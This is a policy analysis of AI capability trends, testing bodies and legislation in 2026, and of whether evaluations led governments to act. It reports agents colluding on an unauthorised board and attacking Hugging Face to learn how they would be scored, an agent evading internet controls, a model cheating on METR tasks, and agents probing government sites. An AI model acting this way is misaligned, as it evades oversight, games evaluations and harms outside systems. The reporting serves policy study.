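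The detection rate also affects the choice between access first and an early rule. In the earlier example, access first was better only if the chance that all four links would hold exceeded about 34%. If tests reveal only 40% of real dangers and the other three links each stay at 80%, that chance is about 20%, and the early rule is better. For attacks on computer networks, UK AISI's record suggests that a well-equipped tester can probably detect much more than 40% of real dangers. The rate may be below 40% for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, or that a model has learned to hide.

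## Whether the evidence arrives in time

A test can find a real danger too late if copies of the model have already spread or officials need two more years to get the authority to act. Whether evidence arrives in time depends on how fast models improve, how long researchers take to produce good evidence, and how long legislators take to make a binding rule.

### How fast models improve

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which was hard to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a task takes a person, and uses it to estimate the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, or a stricter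 80% horizon. A two-hour horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days across models going back to 2019, and every 131 days across those released since 2023. UK AISI used METR's results for leading models since late 2024 to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

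If the best model can do one-hour tasks when a legislature starts work on a bill, then two years later the best model can do tasks of about 11 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months (about 3.4 doublings), or 64 hours if it doubles every four months (six doublings).

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, that length would grow roughly 100-fold in two years.

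None of these figures is precise. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the model's limit. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that models could complete nearly all the tasks in the set it had enlarged the month before. It put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. That now looks less likely, because the November update used much longer tasks and still found fast growth.

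In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend too. UK AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

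The measured pace also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The Decoder reports that the trend for the past year's models also became about 60% steeper, with the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. A government that budgets only for the cheaper test will therefore underestimate both what models can do now and how quickly they are improving.

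### Longer tasks and greater harm

A 64-fold increase in task length would not mean 64 times as much harm. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but could not rule it out for the full range of software engineering work. Models still do badly at some work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations in 2026, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

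A horizon also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a model's horizon whether the model can do a particular dangerous task.

Harm can also rise in jumps. Suppose a certain break-in takes an expert ten hours. A model whose horizon grows from one hour to four is still of little use for it. Growth from four hours to sixteen could make the attack available to thousands of people who lack the skill, and further growth to sixty-four would add little, because those people could already do it. Each step is two doublings, but nearly all of the extra harm comes in the middle one. If the target has someone on watch at night, the attack might fail at all of these horizons. A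 government can use the trend to estimate roughly when a model will reach a given horizon, but it needs other evidence to know at which horizon harm will jump.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Finding out whether AI helps people do something dangerous takes longer than testing the model alone, because the people have to learn and work at their own speed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in biology, with 153 volunteers who had very little laboratory experience. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers used a virus that causes no known disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet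 plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether a volunteer completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no visible difference, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

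The volunteers with AI did better on some tasks. In growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, meaning AI hindered people, to 2.62. A minister could cite the same trial to argue that the danger is small or that AI might more than double a novice's chances.

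The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. OpenAI had released GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, and by the month of publication Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, compared with about 3 for GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

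The trial was still worth running. Experts and forecasters in a separate survey had expected 27% of the volunteers with AI to succeed, about five times the share who did. Models had done very well on written biology tests, and those quick results evidently made them look more useful to novices than they were. Some of the trial's findings will also remain useful after the models it tested are replaced. Growing cells was easier for beginners than expected, and assembling DNA was much harder. Volunteers in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These findings concern people and laboratories, so they can help interpret tests of later models, although the estimate of 1.4 should not be applied to those models.

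A trial like this would not fit into the NSA's review period under the American AI Security Act, even with the extension to 60 days. The laboratory sessions alone took 58 days, which would leave testers two days to analyse the results. Testers would also need to recruit and train the volunteers before receiving the model.

### How long a law takes

Legislation usually takes longer than a trial. The table shows the time from a bill's introduction to the date its main duties apply. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 mainly cover safety plans and incident reports.

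| Law | Introduced | Became law | Duties apply from | Months from introduction to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, after the postponement | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

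The table understates California's delay, because legislators had started with SB 1047 in February 2024. Counting from that failed bill, the state took 23 months. A successful law can save other states some drafting, and Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. But drafting is only part of the delay, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after the governor signed it. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose fairly light requirements. A law that let officials stop a release would probably meet more resistance and take longer.

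A 30-day testing window is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in 30 days, eightfold in the year that SB 53 took, and 45-fold in the 22 months that the RAISE Act took. Even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, it grows almost ninefold in 22 months. Testing a model before release therefore adds little delay. Most of the delay comes when a government waits until it finds a danger before it starts to legislate.

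Governments have a practical deadline because open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When testers find a dangerous cyber ability in the best closed model, a government may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a model that matches it, and the fastest law in the table took about a year.

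Governments can sometimes act without a new law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. When officials already have a suitable power, they do not have to wait for legislation, and testing becomes the main source of delay.

### Whether progress will slow

Governments would have more time if progress slowed. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030 for lack of data or energy, but also that it will continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Some forecasters expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. They attributed part of the recent speed-up to developers devoting a fast-growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once that share is large,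 it cannot keep growing at the same rate. The argument is sensible, but METR's November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do even now. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give task lengths more than 30 times as long. He also finds that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict. Because the data come from real work, they are good evidence that governments may have more time than METR's trend implies.

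OpenAI's figures look different at a lower standard of success. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks in each group stayed similar, the length that agents could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. The lower standard matters because a criminal who can try a hundred targets may be satisfied with 23%, even though a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% standard.

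There is also evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's examination of internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its use of AI in research probably caused most of the increase. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly because the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to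 explain much of the acceleration.

A government cannot safely plan on either a slowdown or an acceleration. A return to seven-month doublings would help a legislature as quick as California's, since task length would grow about threefold instead of eightfold while it worked on a law, but it would not help much with a law that takes as long as the EU's.

### Which evidence can keep pace

Automated capability tests can keep up with new models. METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a time horizon, and it listed one for GPT-5 the same week OpenAI released the model. But a simulated network like Zero Energy takes months to build, so testers have to build the tests for next year's models this year. They also need enough staff. METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

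Investigations inside a company take a few months, which is fast enough to inform policy but often too slow for a decision about one release. METR published its study of Anthropic 12 weeks after starting it. An earlier review took about as long. METR (2026) concluded on 8 May 2026 that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about overall risk. By then Anthropic had given selected users a stronger model, Mythos Preview.

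Trials with volunteers are too slow to keep up with individual models, but governments could make the results less dated by funding a permanent trial that recruits new volunteers every month and gives some of them the newest models. The rest would work without AI and provide a comparison for several generations of models, as long as the tasks stayed the same. Officials could then use quick tests to judge how far a new model differs from those already in the trial. This would be better than relying on a written biology exam or a single trial of models that developers have since replaced, though it would not give a precise answer before a release.

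Evidence about whether a rule works is the slowest to arrive, because researchers can start collecting it only after the rule takes effect. SB 53's first annual report on serious incidents is due on 1 January 2027, about two years after the bill was introduced. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will have grown 64-fold over those two years. The report will mostly cover models that developers have already replaced. With only one year of incidents and no comparable record from before the law, researchers will learn little about whether the law prevented any.

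## Whether evidence has led governments and companies to act

Quick tests are useful only if the results reach people who can act on them and those people then act. The access-first approach depends on both. Researchers can't run experiments on governments to measure how often this happens, so the best evidence is what governments and companies have done since the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where leading developers promised to share their most powerful models with governments for testing.

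### Britain's promised law

Three months after the summit, the Conservative government explained why it would not legislate yet. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the science department's response to a public consultation, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need some binding rules. But they thought acting before they understood the risks would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and make it harder to adapt later. They promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". A government press release that month, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, warned against "quick-fix" rules that would soon be out of date. Computer Weekly reported that the government also admitted voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models.

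This was the open-ended form of access first. UK AISI would test models, and Parliament would legislate later. Because ministers did not say what finding would make them confident enough to legislate, no test result could show that it was time to do so.

Labour won power in July 2024 and used its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, to promise that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. People expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and then a consultation, but neither had appeared by spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion article in favour of an AI law. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), although it did include plans for "sandboxes" where companies could try out AI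 products under controlled conditions.

Ministers had much more evidence by then than in 2024. UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested and watched a model take over a simulated company network. If the government had been waiting only for a better understanding of the risks, it should have been closer to legislating.

The reason for waiting also changed. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Neither argument was that the evidence was too weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law,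 since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the material's owners but is not forbidden to train. Both of Narayan's arguments also concern models built in Britain, but models built anywhere can attack British hospitals and banks.

Narayan sounded more willing to act in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), saying the government would "legislate wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government was also planning some changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. But a House of Commons committee found ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models or to halt an unsafe release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an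 AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament. The bill would create a regulator separate from UK AISI, with powers to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit a release.

Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered the bill unlikely to progress far without government support. The government has also rejected an emergency "kill switch".

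### When Washington interrupted British testing

UK AISI had no legal right to test models, so it could lose access without a change in the law. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reportedly wanted to ensure American models were secure before companies shared them abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

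The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It is unclear how much access the institute had lost. The institute said in a published letter that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan acknowledged the weakness of his position in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, saying that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

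The gap came at a bad time. The request became public in the same week that Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website without permission. A British law making access a condition of selling a model in the country would have given the companies a commercial reason to resist the request. Under voluntary agreements, they lost no British sales by withholding a model from UK AISI. Such a law would still not have guaranteed a test, because the companies might have obeyed Washington and delayed their British launch.

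### Claude Mythos and the June order

The American testing body, now called CAISI, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on unreleased models. CAISI had no permanent legal standing at the time.

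In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber abilities, which prompted talk of stronger measures. On 4 May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting models before release, possibly with the NSA involved. Tom's Hardware described the plan as a possible mandatory review, with Mythos as the catalyst. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, pointed out that a review under the reported plan would not necessarily block a model. She argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a country should not depend on the judgment of a few chief executives.

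President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. The Next Web reported that he worried the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Next Web said the abandoned draft required a 90-day review. Tom's Hardware mentioned the 90 days but did not say the review was compulsory, so the reports agree only that the final version was shorter.

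Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It told agencies to develop a classified test of cyber ability and design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the NSA's director, rather than CAISI, would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

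The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

Evidence about Mythos reached the president, but he chose the weaker option after hearing from people who opposed the stronger one. He had the authority to do more, as he showed within two weeks. That is an ordinary way for a democracy to make policy, but it means the evidence did not determine the response. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the 40 assessments did not determine it either.

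### Export controls and the testers

On 12 June, only ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign national. The whole public, including Americans, lost access until 1 July, presumably because a company cannot easily check the nationality of every customer.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so this decision is where its tests should have mattered most. It appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders, and says the evaluations had little effect. CAISI also played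 only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Transformer relied partly on anonymous sources, and people who lose an argument inside a government often describe the process as political. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments will act on evidence if they have access to test models and the authority to intervene. The government had tested the model, the results were timely and the department was willing to use its power. Restoring access after 19 days was reckless if the tests had found a grave danger that Anthropic hadn't fixed, and the controls were arbitrary if the tests had found little. Outsiders can't tell what the tests found, because in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

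That was one of several setbacks for CAISI. In April the White House had removed its newly appointed head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre to report to it informally. América TeVé's Spanish version of the story, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, says critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money and attention. By then the centre also had a new name built around the word "superintelligence".

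CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer found that the documents companies published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited several vulnerabilities to UK AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier, so money and politics seem to explain the difference better than a lack of skill. Some of its work may also have gone into classified reports, which would not appear in a company's documents.

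### From Hugging Face to the White House accord

The most alarming evidence of 2026 came from an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, not from a government test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents, which were taking part in a cyber evaluation, had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them.

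The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and no testing body gave any warning. UK AISI and CAISI test models that companies hand over, usually shortly before release. To catch this, they would have needed to see OpenAI's internal testing, and neither had a right to do so. No federal AI law required OpenAI to report the break-in, and California's reporting requirement did not cover it.

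The federal response was voluntary. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. The same day, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order placed no duties on companies. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that even voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign. A company that promised an outside audit and skipped it might have to explain why if its model later caused damage.

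Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits what happened to Hugging Face, so the incident seems to have shaped what the companies promised, but it did not give the government any power to enforce those promises.

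Congress made less progress. On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill and no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the earliest chance to work on a bill would be the session after the election.

The election on 3 November changed who will decide AI policy in Congress. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, however, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than cyberattacks. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, according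 to Crowell & Moring. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two AI safety bills, won a seat in the House.

Members of both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the cause and tell Congress. The plan is meant to get findings to people who can act on them, although it is odd for legislators to depend on personal contacts when the government already employs testers. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer renewed his call for compulsory reviews at an event on 17 November. No binding federal rule on frontier models had followed by early December.

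### What companies did without a legal duty

Companies can act faster than legislatures, and some had promised to, but Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the third version of its safety policy, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

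The reason for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every developer adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. The promise is therefore weakest when competition puts the most pressure on safety. The risk of losing the lead is also a good argument for a law, since a duty that applies to every company removes most of the fear of being overtaken, at least within one country.

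Anthropic still acted on evidence two months after weakening its pledge, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. But holding back a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than pausing development, because the company can still sell the model to selected customers and use it in its own work.

OpenAI repeatedly acted on evidence in the second half of 2026 without any legal duty to do so. On 7 August, before it knew whether the cyber abilities of its model Astra were critical, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level.

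OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Reaching OpenAI's highest warning level therefore led to restrictions on use but did not stop the release. The safeguards may have reduced the danger enough to justify that decision, but OpenAI itself defined the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards.

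OpenAI went further later in the month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something that had already gone wrong. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

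Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do it is better evidence of sincerity than any policy document. The testing also worked as intended, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. But the company was under Senate investigation by then and facing calls for regulation, so it had reasons to be careful that may not last. No law prevented it from releasing the model. By 1 December UK AISI was publishing results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the halt had not delayed OpenAI for long.

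### Knowledge or shocks

The main episodes are set out below.

| Episode | Source of the evidence | Power available | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's promised bill, 2024–2026 | Nearly three years of UK AISI tests | UK AISI can only advise | No government bill by November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April–June 2026 | Anthropic's own assessment, then UK AISI's tests | The president can direct agencies | An order setting up voluntary access |
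| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | CAISI's tests, with little reported influence | Export controls | Public access stopped for 19 days |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A real attack during a company's own evaluation | No federal AI law | Pauses at OpenAI and, later, a voluntary accord |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI's own framework | Release with restricted cyber abilities |
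| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI's own choice | Release shelved |

Defenders of access first can say that the government has been learning how to act, and that its years of testing were preparation for a law that is now closer. UK AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts, whom Britain would struggle to recruit during a crisis. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The Commons committee wants it to supply the technical evidence for decisions that ministers would make and a new regulator would enforce.

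Narayan made a version of this argument in his October speech. He said the laws Parliament passed before 1833 to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. He is right that a law without experts can be useless, but the inspectors of 1833 could also enter a mill without the owner's permission and make rules that bound him. UK AISI has the expertise without those powers, so the comparison supports the committee's proposal better than it supports the current arrangement.

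Critics can answer that governments acted when something frightened them or when politics allowed it, and that the testers played little part. Anthropic's decision about Mythos prompted the June order, industry figures helped to weaken it, and a break-in came before the accord. The timing fits this account better. A comparison between countries also supports it, because testing access has evidently been neither necessary nor sufficient for legislation. Negotiators agreed the EU's AI Act in December 2023, within weeks of Britain setting up its institute, and California passed SB 53 without a testing body of its own. Britain still has no law on frontier models, although its testing body is the best funded in the world.

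Evidence does seem to help with smaller decisions. Companies list the flaws that UK AISI finds and can fix them before release, and they have repeatedly done this voluntarily. The two accounts are also compatible, since shocks may decide when a government acts while the people it has already trained influence what it does. But the American record gives little support to the second claim. When the administration and members of Congress looked for someone to judge dangerous models, they mostly turned to the NSA, and in June officials appear to have made the biggest decision of the year without giving the testers' results much weight.

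Any estimate of how often governments act on warnings depends on what counts as a warning and what counts as a response. In the worked example earlier, an early rule was better than access first if officials acted on a timely warning less than about 66% of the time. Suppose five events in 2026 count as warnings: Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's similar breaches, UK AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra and the intrusion in Australia. The US government made one binding response, if the June export controls count as a response to Mythos. A government that acts on 66% of warnings would have about a 5% chance of responding to at most one of the five, compared with about 19% for a government that acts on half.

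The calculation assumes that the warnings were independent, so it may make the case against access first look stronger than it is. All five came within about six months, under one president, and nearly all concerned models from two companies. A different president might have signed the May draft. If the administration in office would have resisted binding rules whatever the evidence, the five warnings amount to a single case, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

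The public record is also biased towards failure, because the news rarely covers a flaw that a tester finds and the company quietly repairs, and CAISI has been unable to publish its own successes since June. Legislatures need time too. Even in California, a year passed between the introduction of SB 53 and its first duties taking effect, and Congress has had less than five months since the attack on Hugging Face. The lack of a federal law in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether one is coming. Britain's delay is harder to excuse, because ministers wrote in February 2024 that binding rules would be needed, and three prime ministers have since had the chance to propose them.
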